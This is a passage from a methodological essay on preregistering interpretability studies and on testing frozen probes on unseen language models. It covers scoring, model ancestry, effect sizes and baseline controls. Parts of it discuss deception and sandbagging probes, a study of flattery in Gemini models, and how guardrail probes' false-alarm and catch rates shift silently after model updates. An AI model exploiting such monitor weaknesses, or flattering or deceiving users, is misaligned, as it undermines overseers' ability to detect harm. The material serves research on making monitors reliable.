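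The failures may be the most convincing part of the record. For Gemma, the team had frozen layers 55 and 58, but the held-out data showed that layers 58 and 60 mattered most. The team still scored the predictions at the frozen layers, which accounts for Gemma's near misses. In Qwen, the expected separation between plus and minus appeared at layer 79 rather than at the two frozen layers, and the team recorded a miss.

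The record also lets readers catch inconsistencies. Agarwal and colleagues' main text describes Gemma's layers 58 and 60 as the ones frozen on discovery data, but their appendix contradicts this. The Gemma flip rates in the table come from steering those two layers, so these rates are weaker confirmation than the others.

### When a prediction can be neither right nor wrong

Scoring a test that breaks down as a pass or a fail would mislead, so Li and Sreedhar (2026) prepared a third verdict, "unscoreable", in *Natural Ungrokking*. They trained small language models and looked for rules that a model learns and later loses. For example, partway through training on web text, a model would continue "Sue cried because" with "she", but by the end it preferred "he". Of their 42 registered predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 were unscoreable.

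Li and Sreedhar set the conditions for this verdict in advance. Their main internal measure was the average of log p(she) − log p(he). If it never reached 0.5 during training, which would make "she" about 1.6 times as likely as "he", they discarded the reading, because the model had never shown a clear preference that it could lose. They also edited the training text to weaken the pronoun rule. If an edit also damaged unrelated abilities, they did not count the result as evidence about the rule.

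Under this second condition, the team marked one edit's predicted effect on the model's behaviour as unscoreable, although it would otherwise have passed, because the edit damaged unrelated abilities in two of three training runs. The ledger shows 22 passes out of 42, or 22 out of the 34 that could be scored, and a reader needs both figures. The team had also named in advance seven results that would count against its broader claims, and two of them occurred.

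"Unscoreable" is a fair verdict only if the team sets the conditions for it before seeing the results. Otherwise, the team could use it to discard failures. A sensible condition for scoring a frozen probe would be that a new probe trained on the target model can detect the property. If the new probe also fails, the frozen probe's failure is weak evidence about transfer.

### The argument for preregistration, and the objections

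The argument has four steps:

1. Findings depend on choices that a competent researcher could make either way.
2. People who make those choices after seeing the results tend to favour the result they want, often without noticing.
3. A dated plan lets readers see which choices came before the results.
4. Readers therefore have reason to trust a planned result more than the same result without a plan.

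Mahale's flip rates are evidence for the first step, at least for circuits, and the students who would have gone back to the test set are evidence for the second. Most objections are about whether the dated plan shows what it is meant to.

Researchers often publish a hash of their plan, a short string computed from the file's contents. Changing a single character in the file gives a different hash, so anyone can check that the file is still the same. But a hash contains no date, so somebody could write the plan after the experiment and hash it then. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of networks of language models, acknowledges that its timestamps and hashes are local records, not entries in a third-party registry. Lu argues that a researcher who has committed a prediction to git cannot revise it later without leaving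 evidence. That is only true if somebody else holds a copy of the history, because git allows users to set the date of a commit and to rewrite old ones. Before the run, a researcher can deposit the plan with a registry or post just the hash somewhere public, which proves that the plan existed by then without revealing it.

A reliable date still doesn't show that the experiment came afterwards. A clinical trial takes many people and often several years, so it would be hard to run one secretly and register it later. Running a probe on a downloaded model may take minutes. A researcher could try it on ten models, register a prediction about the four where it worked, and then present a second run on those four as confirmation.

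Jessica Hullman, one of Hofman's co-authors, concedes in a blog post, *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, that preregistration is "still an honor system". But she argues that a plan helps honest researchers notice when they are trying harder with the methods they care about, or have stopped looking for mistakes because the numbers are good, and she considers these habits a bigger problem than fraud. I think this is a good reason to write a plan, but a weaker reason for a stranger to believe the result. Making an early run impossible gives stronger protection. The organisers of some machine-learning competitions do this by keeping the test labels to themselves, and a team can do it by registering its plan for a model that nobody has released yet.

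Some teams try to enforce the order with software. Lu's project, which used an AI agent to do the computing, tested whether ideas from solid-state physics could help compress language models. It included a script meant to block anyone from building or publishing a paper unless a preregistration file predated the final experiment. In September 2026, Lu found that none of the project's three settings files activated the script. The script kept no log of its runs, and Lu found no evidence that it had ever run. Another part of the script was supposed to detect numerical claims but found none in the manuscript. In a separate test, it classified the "50K" in "50K tokens" as a temperature in kelvin. Lu called what remained "a record, not a gate". Before relying on such a script, a team should try to break the rule and see whether the script stops them.

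A plan can also change so often that it becomes unclear what it committed anyone to. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes*, disclosed 44 amendments to their protocol. Results from the development data prompted many of them, and the team added one of its three hypotheses after seeing an encouraging result there. Such changes are legitimate as long as the final test data remain unopened, as the team reports they did, but readers need the full list to judge them. Mahale keeps an append-only file of departures from the plan and marks each one as decided before or after seeing the result it affected. Despite the careful planning, Lin and colleagues' final test covered 64 days in which only five price spikes began, too few to settle the question.

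### A plan can measure the wrong thing

Even a plan that is registered in advance and followed exactly may not measure what the researchers care about. If someone had registered the repost study as a yes-or-no question, its near-perfect accuracy would have been just as misleading. Hofman and colleagues hope that writing the research question next to the metric will make people notice when the two don't match, but they don't claim it always will.

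In one example from Lu's project, a study measured how a model's attention to earlier tokens falls with distance. Software often pads short texts with meaningless tokens so that all inputs have the same length, and in this study padding took up on average 84% of the 512 positions. A planned comparison with a second study gave a correlation of 0.52, which met the prediction made beforehand. When Lu later excluded the padding, the correlation fell to 0.05, because the original numbers mostly described padding.

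In a follow-up study in the same project, the team had to choose one of three related measures to track across model sizes, and did so before it had any data. The chosen measure turned out to vary the least of the three, and the main test gave an ambiguous result.

The best protection is to run the entire analysis on the source model first, including on cases where the answer is already known, and to register it only once it works there. This would probably have exposed the padding. If a fault still appears later, the researcher can report both the registered result and the corrected one. Mahale did this when comparing how often the findings differed with how often the circuits behaved differently. The registered analysis gave a gap of 0.33, above the pass mark of 0.10. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, the gap fell short of the pass mark at six of ten sizes.

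Another worry is that preregistration discourages exploration. One of the six PhD students realised that his earlier work on transformers would have been hard to preregister, because he hadn't known what he was looking for. That seems right, and it is a reason not to require preregistration for every study. The worry matters less for frozen probes, because the exploration is finished before the plan takes effect.

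Preregistering a study doesn't oblige anyone to publish it. If ten teams register a transfer test and only the two successful ones write it up, readers will overestimate how often the test succeeds, even though both teams followed their plans. Registered reports solve this, but they need a willing journal. Lu's project instead keeps a public catalogue in which every completed study must appear, including the failures. Seventeen of the eighteen studies it lists had negative results.

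### Who compares the plan with the paper

A preregistration helps only if somebody reads it. Anyone who compares the main text of the sign-error study with its appendix can see the inconsistency about Gemma's layers, but few readers of a long paper will do that. Hullman warns against treating preregistration in itself as evidence of good science.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for this kind of checking. It begins with two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network carries out the same mathematical operation. A third paper later showed that both were partly right, but that their methods made direct comparison impossible. The proposed system has three parts: a public platform where researchers can post replications, criticisms and negative results at any time; guidelines developed from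 those discussions; and tools that trace each claim back to the experiments and assumptions behind it. Auditors would ask, among other things, whether a hypothesis was preregistered or came after the results.

They illustrate how an audit might work with an imaginary study of a model that reads patient descriptions and flags possible heart attacks. The researchers claim to have found the components responsible, because activating them raises the probability of the label "urgent". The auditors rerun the experiment and get the same numbers. But when they compare "urgent" directly with "not urgent", they find that several of the components don't affect that choice, or even favor "not urgent". They reject the claim and ask for a new study with preregistered metrics.

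Preregistration alone would not have caught this error, since the researchers could have registered the probability of "urgent" as their metric. The auditors found it because they had the model, the prompts and the code, and could calculate a quantity that wasn't in the plan.

Lan and colleagues anticipate the complaint that interpretability is too young for standards. They answer that guidelines can start out minimal and change as researchers learn more, and that the research will be harder to organise once there is much more of it. The proposal is untested, and they had not yet recruited any users for the platform when they published the proposal. The platform would depend on researchers spending time checking other people's work, for which they currently get little credit.

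## What counts as an unseen model

Researchers use "held-out" for anything from new prompts on the source model to another company's model that came out months later. These tests support different claims, and it helps to arrange them as a ladder:

| What is new | Example | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Unused requests from the same dataset | The probe did not just memorise its training examples |
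| Dataset | Sandbagging after training on role-play | The probe does not depend on the quirks of one dataset |
| Training seed | The same design and data with a new random start | The result is not an accident of one training run |
| Size | Pythia 410M after Pythia 160M | The result holds at other scales within a family |
| Family | Gemma after Llama | The result does not depend on one developer's design and data |
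| Release date | A model released after the researcher fixed the plan | Nobody tuned the probe or chose the model by looking at the scores |

The target gets further from the source across the first five rungs. The last rung concerns what the researcher could have known about the target. If a developer releases a lightly fine-tuned update of the source model next month, the update is unseen but almost the same model. A study therefore needs to report both how closely the target is related to the source and what anyone knew about the target when the plan was fixed.

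### New seeds and new sizes

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance by its architecture, its random starting weights and its training data. Researchers examine a few instances and usually want to draw conclusions about many more, as they do with patients in a clinical trial. But nobody has a list of all language models to sample from, and researchers seldom say which population they mean.

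The smallest change that produces a new model is a different random seed. Trott compared models that differ this way by studying their attention heads, the parts of an attention module that each select earlier tokens to draw information from. Trott looked for heads that mostly select the previous token in Pythia, a family of small open models made for research, using nine seeds at each of four sizes. These heads appeared at nearly the same point in every model, after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. They developed somewhat earlier and faster in larger models. Their location in the network was less consistent, especially between sizes.

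*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports a similar result for heads that help with ambiguous words. Across seeds of the smallest Pythia model, the ability developed along much the same course, but the layer containing the key heads varied.

A rule such as "read layer 4" may fail even on a copy of the source model retrained from a new seed. Claims about particular heads are even less likely to transfer, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, as Trott points out in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*. Retraining also gives the residual stream new coordinates, so a frozen probe would need alignment. A fine-tuned successor inherits the source model's coordinates, so an unaligned probe may work better on it than on a retrained copy, even if the successor behaves quite differently from the source and the copy behaves almost identically.

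### Shared ancestry

Models with different names or sizes can share an origin. Meta made Llama 3.2 1B and 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, which means cutting parts out of it and training what was left. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) identified which layers of the larger model each layer of the smaller ones came from. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Meta's Llama 2 70B. Anyone who fitted a probe on Llama 2 and tested it on Miqu as "a Mistral model" would have been testing it on a related model.

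The simpler of their two tests relies on the fact that shuffling an MLP's hidden units, together with their weights, leaves the model's output unchanged. A model and its fine-tuned descendant should have similar units in the same positions, whereas two models with separate random starts should do so only by chance. The test measures how well two models' weights match, then repeats the measurement after each of many shuffles of one model's units. If the original order matches better than all of 99 shuffles, the p-value is 1/100.

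Zhu and colleagues applied tests of this kind to 21 models that share Llama 2's architecture. They found all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs, including those with Llemma, a mathematics model trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2. Somebody could hide a model's origin by reordering its units, so the team built a second test that matches up the units first. This second test also works on models with different architectures.

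Both tests define independence narrowly, as separate random initialization. Two models can therefore count as independent even if they were trained on the same text or one was trained on the other's outputs. This leaves some difficult cases for a probe study.

In January 2025, DeepSeek released several Qwen2.5 models that it had fine-tuned on reasoning written by its R1 model. Their weights derive from Qwen2.5, but their style of reasoning comes from R1. For a probe fitted on Qwen2.5, they are successors. For a probe fitted on R1, their weights are independent of the source model's, but they were trained to imitate its reasoning. If the probe actually detects one of R1's writing habits, it might pass on these models because they share that habit. A study should not count them as a new family in either case.

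Two families trained on much the same web text are harder to classify. OpenLLaMA, for example, is an open reproduction of Meta's first LLaMA models. The two families were trained separately, so neither inherited the other's weights. They could still have learned the same accidental association, for instance if false claims on the web tend to be written in a particular style. If a probe passed on both, that would suggest that training on this kind of text reliably produces the result, but not that the result would hold for a model trained on different text. Since most developers train on the public web, complete independence may be impossible, and a study can only report the overlap that developers disclose.

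Researchers can also estimate how closely models are related by comparing what they write. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses one such method, PhyloLM, as a comparison. PhyloLM treats each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of the reply as a variant of that gene. Models that often begin their replies in the same way count as close relatives. This method doesn't require access to weights and might detect that one model had learned from another's outputs. With chat models, however, the first four characters may reflect conversational style more than ancestry.

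### When a held-out model is used up

A researcher may know a lot about a model before running the planned test on it. Suppose a deception probe would transfer to half of all models, and a truth probe with published results works on 80% of those models and 20% of the others. If the researcher registers the deception test only on models where the truth probe worked, the test can be expected to pass on 80% of them. Each test is still confirmatory for its own model, because nobody has seen the deception scores, but the 80% pass rate would overstate the 50% rate for models in general. The researcher could avoid this problem by testing every model on a fixed list, or by limiting the claim to models on which the truth probe works.

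A model is no longer held out once its test result influences a later choice about the probe. Suppose a frozen probe fails on Gemma, and the researcher then reads activations at 70% of the network's depth instead of 60%. The new probe depends on Gemma's result, even though its weights weren't trained on Gemma's activations, so testing it on Gemma counts as validation rather than confirmation. If a worthless probe has a 5% chance of passing each test, ten independent attempts give it about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of passing at least once.

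Writing new prompts for Gemma would not solve this, because the new depth may suit only Gemma. Other people's results can also make a model count as seen. Anyone who has read which layer of a popular Llama model works best for detecting deception can no longer choose a layer for that model without that knowledge.

Because few model families are available, it makes sense to test on one at a time and use each result to plan the next test, as Agarwal and colleagues did in their sign-error study.

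### Training new models on demand

A researcher who can train more models is not short of them. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (ICML 2026), Bugaud does this with Elman networks, which are small recurrent networks that read a sequence one item at a time and feed their internal state back in at each step. The mechanism under study was a set of dimensions in that state that do not vary with the input. Bugaud's procedure, Predict-Intervene-Validate, has three stages.

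In the prediction stage, the researcher uses the mechanism to make a prediction that could turn out wrong, and registers the decision rule before generating any test data. Bugaud's blind predictions for 300 fresh networks had an AUROC of 0.97. At the preregistered threshold, 97.8% of the positive predictions were correct, and the rule found 92.0% of the positive cases. If 100 of the 300 networks were positive, it would have found 92 and raised about two false alarms. Bugaud also tested 15 candidate hypotheses against preregistered thresholds and rejected 13, so the thresholds were evidently not easy to meet.

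In the second stage, the researcher intervenes on the network by editing its weights or holding part of its state fixed. All 393 of Bugaud's interventions broke the mechanism as predicted. The last stage checks whether the claim holds outside the original conditions. Bugaud moved to 12.5 times the original scale and kept the hyperparameters (the settings a researcher chooses) unchanged, but did not test a frozen probe. All 160 tests passed.

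Small networks make this possible because they take so little computing to train. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained 1,392 small image networks for one experiment in *From Plato to Aristotle* in 4.9 hours of total run time, or about 13 seconds each. Language models need far more computing. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a Pythia model with 410 million parameters and 300 billion training tokens needs about 7 × 10²⁰ operations. A graphics processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take three weeks to train one such model and more than 17 years to train 300. A model with 8 billion parameters would need about twenty times as much computing as the Pythia model for the same amount of text.

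Three hundred easily made networks with the same basic design provide strong evidence about that design but little about other kinds of network. Researchers who study language models, including Shi and colleagues, have the opposite problem. They can compare several designs, but they have only a few models of each and must take those as developers release them.

### Registering for the next release

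Researchers who cannot train a new model can wait for one to be released. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose this in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* for studies that use language models to label data, where a researcher could keep rewording the prompt until the labels show the desired effect. The researcher finalizes the procedure using current models, registers it with criteria for which future models are eligible, and runs the confirmatory analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards.

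They tried the rule on two tasks with no effect to find. In one, models classified 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or by AI. Public chatbots did not exist then, so they took the correct share of AI reviews to be zero. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The later day had fewer calories in about half of the pairs.

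The team used 11 configurations, which differed in prompts, sampling settings and whether the model saw items one at a time or in batches. A configuration counted as having "hacked" a model if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI, or chose the later day in at least 53% of the diary pairs.

Thomas and colleagues registered their plan on 25 March 2026. Eligible models were general-purpose chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, excluding small and specialised versions. If more than half of a model's answers were invalid, the next eligible model would replace it. The first eligible model was xAI's Grok 4.20, released six days after registration. Seven combinations of task and configuration had produced a false result on the preceding model, GPT 5.4, and only one of them also did so on Grok 4.20. Across all the releases in the study, the false result disappeared on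 the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries.

Many of the diary hacks were probably luck. Across all valid runs, 24% reached the 53% mark. Among configurations that had just hacked one model, 27% hacked the next, so success on one model barely predicted success on the next. For the reviews, the corresponding figures were 12% and 26%, which suggests that some configurations misled successive models in the same way. Waiting for a new model therefore protects well against a lucky result, but less well against a bias that many models share. For example, a probe that really detects prompt length would probably pass on the next model too.

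Waiting for new models without a prior commitment would not have been enough. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked by at least one configuration, so a researcher who searched again on each new model would often have found one that worked.

An interpretability version would need access to the new model's weights, because a probe needs activations. Thomas and colleagues reached every model through an API that returned text. Eligible models would have to be publicly downloadable, unless a developer agreed to run the frozen probe on its own unreleased model. For the four companies in the study, the median wait from a random date to the next eligible release was ten days. Restricting the list to downloadable models from unrelated families could make the wait longer.

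Besides everything in the frozen probe file, the registration would have to settle:

- which families and sizes are eligible, and whether they must pass an independence test against the source model;
- how to produce and label the test cases, since a study of lying needs examples in which the new model actually lies;
- when to move on to another model, for instance if even a refitted probe cannot detect the property.

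The last rule needs particular care because, if a researcher could reject a model after seeing the frozen probe's score, the first eligible model would no longer be the one that counts.

### Predicting a comparison before making it

Researchers can also make blind predictions about existing models, as long as nobody has yet made the comparison they are predicting. Shi and colleagues did this in a study of whether larger language models have representations more similar to those of vision models. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a common measure of this similarity. Researchers give a vision model a set of images and a language model the captions, then compare the distances among the images in the first model with the distances among the captions in the second. A CKA of 1 means the two patterns of distances match, apart from overall scale.

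Even if the captions are randomly reassigned to the images, CKA is above zero. Its average value is then

chance CKA = √(d_A × d_B) / (m − 1)

Here m is the number of image-caption pairs, and d_A and d_B are the effective numbers of dimensions used by the two models. If a model's activations have variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on along their main directions, then d = (Σλ)² / Σλ². Three equal variances give d = 3, while variances of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5. With 1,024 pairs and d = 200 for both models, chance CKA is about 0.20.

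Each d comes from a single model, so the team could forecast the chance level before comparing any two models. Earlier work had found that CKA largely stopped growing with model size after a correction for chance. Shi and colleagues suspected that the growth came from taking the highest score over all pairs of layers, because the chance level of that maximum can grow with model size. They formed this explanation after seeing results from BLOOMZ, a multilingual family, so they could not use BLOOMZ to test it. For three other families, they froze their predictions before calculating any similarity score that involved the new models.

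The trends in the table are rank correlations between a language model's size and its CKA, averaged over 17 vision models.

| Family | New models | Trend before correction | Trend after correction | Outcome of the main predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 | 13B, 30B | 0.68 | −0.85 | Trend fell by at least 0.10, as predicted |
| OpenLLaMA | 13B | 0.88 | 0.18 | Forecast the order in 30 of 34 comparisons, all correctly |
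| Pythia | Seven, from 70M to 6.9B | 0.93 | 0.89 | Predicted fall of 0.10 not confirmed; forecast the order in 352 of 357 comparisons, all correctly |

Only the Pythia study included a preregistered confirmatory test, and its main prediction failed. The chance level behaved as forecast, but raw similarity grew about four times as fast, so the correction had little effect on the trend. The team could forecast the chance level from features of single models, but not the raw similarity. A secondary prediction for LLaMA-1 also failed. The team expected the trend to stay positive if it corrected each pair of layers before taking the maximum, but the trend reversed to −0.88.

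The 352 correct forecasts are weaker evidence than they look because they come from just 21 pairs of language models, each compared with 17 vision models, and all seven language models learned from the same data in the same order. The forecasts also used the measured raw similarity scores, and only the chance thresholds came from the frozen predictions. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the OpenLLaMA forecasts were almost certain to be right if the thresholds were right.

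A probe study could copy the design by using each model's unlabelled activations to forecast where a frozen probe will work, then finalising the forecast before scoring any labelled examples. Researchers wouldn't have to wait for a new model to be released, but readers would have to trust that nobody ran the comparison early. Shi and colleagues rely on file creation times to show the order of events. For LLaMA-1, they also wrote an automatic check of that order, but it inspected an unused folder.

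## Effect size, significance and the number of models

When a frozen probe is tested on a new model, the effect size measures how well it works, while a significance test measures how likely chance alone would be to produce a result at least as good. With enough test prompts, even a nearly useless probe can produce a highly significant result. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), a study of language models that take on another model's identity, lists one preregistered hypothesis as "confirmed but negligible" because the effect was only 1.2 percentage points.

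### How much of a probe's performance survives

An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing, so only the part above 0.5 reflects any skill. The share of that part which survives a move to a new model is

share kept = (AUROC on target − 0.5) / (AUROC on source − 0.5)

If chance is 0.50, a probe that scores 0.90 on the source and 0.70 on the target keeps half of its above-chance score (0.20/0.40). Dividing the raw scores would give 78%, and would give 56% even for a probe that had fallen to chance.

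Researchers can also divide the frozen probe's margin above chance by that of a probe refitted on the target model. If chance is 0.50, the frozen probe scores 0.70 and the refitted probe scores 0.75, the frozen probe achieves 0.20/0.25, or 80%, of the refitted probe's margin. Most of the drop from 0.90 to 0.70 then comes from the target being harder to read, with only 0.05 due to freezing.

Another effect size is the distance d between the average scores of the two classes, measured in standard deviations. Suppose the scores in each class follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread. The difference between a random positive score and a random negative one then has mean d and variance 2, and the AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

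AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. If d = 0.8, the AUROC is Φ(0.57), or 0.71. If the classes have different spreads, the formula in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) is equivalent to dividing the difference between the means by √(σ₀² + σ₁²) before applying Φ.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) explains that a small effect is about the difference in average height between 15- and 16-year-old girls, and a large one the difference between 13- and 18-year-old girls. These labels don't suit a monitor well, so the last column of the table gives the share of harmful requests a probe would catch if its threshold were set to flag 1% of harmless ones, assuming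 scores for both kinds of request are normally distributed with equal spread.

| d | Cohen's label | AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Small | 0.56 | 2% |
| 0.5 | Medium | 0.64 | 3% |
| 0.8 | Large | 0.71 | 6% |
| 1.81 | | 0.90 | 30% |
| 2.33 | | 0.95 | 50% |
| 3.29 | | 0.99 | 83% |

A probe with a "large" effect size would miss 94% of the harmful requests. AUROC also understates losses near the top of its range. A probe that falls from 0.99 to 0.95 keeps 92% of its above-chance AUROC, but the share of harmful requests it catches drops from 83% to 50%.

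### Why the AUROC can hold while the threshold fails

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to flag harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with a later version without changing the probe or threshold. In the worst case, replacing Mistral 7B with its instruction-tuned version raised the share of harmless prompts flagged from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC barely changed, from 0.917 to 0.911. When they replaced an earlier version of the instruction-tuned model with a later one, the probe flagged far fewer harmless prompts, but the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 74% to 37%. The AUROC again barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973.

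A uniform rise in the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged but can increase the false positive rate at a fixed threshold. If harmless scores are normally distributed, a threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If every score rose by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold would be only 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean, and about 15% of harmless prompts would score above it.

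Shire and Kim tested an explanation of this kind. They took each harmless prompt's old score x and gave the whole set the mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ that they measured after the update:

new score = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

They then counted how many of these scores crossed the threshold. The predicted change in the false-alarm rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of 63 preregistered cases. Most of these cases were easy to predict because the rate had hardly changed. In the 22 cases where it had moved, 77% of the predictions were that close. The change in the spread of the scores mattered as well as the change in their mean. Because the calculation uses scores from the updated model, it can explain a failure but not forecast one.

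New data can have the same effect on a single model, as Tsatsos's thresholds showed. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) moved probes between 20 subject areas, and the average AUROC fell only from 0.952 to 0.943. However, a threshold set for 5% false alarms gave 7% in the median pair of subjects and more than 25% in the worst pairs.

Accuracy can also hide a probe's usefulness when positive cases are uncommon. In *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), probes predicted whether a model had watched enough of a video to answer a question. On the test sets where only 13% to 29% of cases were positive, the probes had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.76, but even the best threshold beat a constant answer of "not ready" by less than 3 percentage points in accuracy. The probes' ranking was still useful for deciding which clips to answer first. A plan for a frozen monitor therefore needs the AUROC, as well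 as the false-alarm rate and catch rate at the threshold it carries over.

### Floors, ceilings and text-only classifiers

Chance is often the wrong zero. If harmful requests in a dataset contain words like "bomb" and harmless ones don't, a classifier that sees only the text will score well, and a probe with the same score has shown nothing about the model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is what simple features of the input already predict, and the ceiling is what the full input could predict:

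share of headroom = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Probes with very different scores can recover similar shares of the headroom above a baseline. Garg probed scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, and scored the results by R², the proportion of variation that a prediction explains. On one dataset the probe's R² was 0.81, but a simple technical measurement already set a floor of 0.60, so the probe recovered 57% of the headroom. On another dataset the probe's R² was only 0.57, but the floor was 0.13, and the probe recovered 52%.

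Garg also revisited four well-known studies of language models and trained classifiers on surface features such as short runs of letters and words. The table shows some of the results.

| What the probe predicts | Measure | Text-only floor | Published probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations in New York City | R² | 0.33 | 0.22 and 0.36 |
| Othello board as black, white or empty | Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.74 |
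| Othello board as mine, theirs or empty | Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | Accuracy | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| A user's age, gender, education and status | Accuracy | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |

The two New York scores come from a small and a large Llama 2 model. For Othello, the baseline uses which player placed each disc but does not track which discs have flipped. The mine-or-theirs probe clearly beats this baseline, but the black-or-white probe does not. The user-attribute probes do no better than a text classifier. This doesn't prove that the model lacks the information, because the conversations were written to reveal the attribute and the text alone was nearly enough to identify it.

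The truth probes' score comes from a transfer test. Within a dataset of number comparisons, the wording reveals the answer, so the floor, meaning the score achievable from wording alone, is 0.97 or more. Wording from number comparisons doesn't help with Spanish translations, so the floor there drops to chance and the probe's 0.97 becomes impressive. Moving a frozen probe to a new model with the same prompts doesn't lower the floor, because both models read the same words and a probe that detects a telltale word can pass on both. The remedy is to run a text-only classifier on the same test prompts, for harmful-request probes as much as for truth probes.

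The ceiling, or best possible score, can also change with the test data. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies into one estimate, then tested them on noisier data. The R² of a probe for one internal quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best possible R² also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe's share of the headroom rose from 78% to 82%. The lower R² was therefore not evidence that the model's representation had got worse. A frozen probe's score may drop for the same reason if the new model's test cases are harder to tell apart. Nobody can calculate the ceiling for most language-model tasks. Garg sets it to 1 in those cases, which can only make the share look smaller.

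### Shuffled labels, control tasks and random networks

A permutation test shows what a method finds when there is nothing to find. The researcher shuffles the labels among the examples, scores the probe again, and repeats this B times. If b of the shuffled scores match or beat the real one, then

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

With 100 label shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. For a fully frozen probe, shuffling the target's test labels is enough. For a probe chosen by a search, such as the one over 192 combinations of layer, position and probe type described earlier, the researcher should repeat the whole search on each shuffle and compare the best real score with the best score from each shuffle. This accounts for the search without requiring an estimate of how independent the 192 results are. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) compared the overlap it measured between probes with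 the overlap from shuffled labels. The ratios were 0.83 and 1.01, so the measured overlap was no evidence of anything shared.

A control task checks whether a probe is flexible enough to learn the answers by itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed the idea in 2019. They gave each word an arbitrary label and trained a probe to predict it. If a probe gets 95% on parts of speech and 90% on the arbitrary labels, most of its accuracy may come from memorization, and the 5-point gap is more informative than the 95%.

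Researchers probe a network with the same architecture but random weights to test whether the model's training had anything to do with the result, which neither check can show. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to human emotions, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested.

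The AI version used BERT, an early language model from Google, with its trained weights replaced by random ones. Even on this network, a probe for whether a film review was positive or negative did better than guessing. The researchers then used 1,000 sentences to compare probes on the trained BERT with probes on 100 random versions of it. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks.

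A probe can work well on a random network because the network still gives different words different vectors. The probe can learn which vectors go with "awful" and "wonderful" even though the network has learned nothing. The same effect appeared when probes predicted the locations of places. In Pythia 160M, a probe on the raw word vectors explained about 45% of the variation in places' coordinates, and the figure was still about 38% after the vectors had passed through random layers. The trained model's later layers did better, so training had added something, but far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

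A strictly frozen probe should usually score near chance on a randomised copy of the target model because the coordinates no longer match, which makes this check too easy to be useful. The check is harder to pass when a researcher first aligns the source model with the randomised target. If the probe still works after alignment, the words in the prompts may be enough to explain its success.

Statistical methods can fix some of these errors. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes estimation error, which more data and proper corrections reduce, from non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit the data equally well. In its smallest example, a network copies its input x to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Disabling B leaves the output unchanged, which suggests that A produces it, but disabling A suggests the same of B. Repeating these tests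 won't resolve the conflict, but a different experiment does. Setting either unit alone to 1 when x is 0 turns the output on, which shows that both are part of the mechanism.

If every harmful request in a dataset is a command and every harmless one is a question, a probe that detects commands will score as well as one that detects harm. Adding a million similar requests would narrow the confidence interval, but neither that nor testing five more models on the same requests would show which property the probe detects. Adding harmless commands and harmful questions would make it possible to tell the two apart.

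### Thousands of prompts on one model are still one model

A significance test depends on the number of independent observations. If a claim is about language models in general, the observations are models, no matter how many prompts each one answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes the typical mistake of treating 1,000 replies from one model as if they came from 1,000 participants.

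*The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Gemini models, includes a correction of its own figures that shows how much this can matter. It had 8,830 replies, but they came from only 350 prompts, about 25 replies to each. Replies to the same prompt resembled one another, with a correlation ρ of 0.171. When each cluster holds m observations, the usual correction, called the design effect, is

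design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is about 5.15, so the 8,830 replies carried as much information as about 1,716 independent ones, and the published confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. The main effects were large enough to remain significant with the wider intervals.

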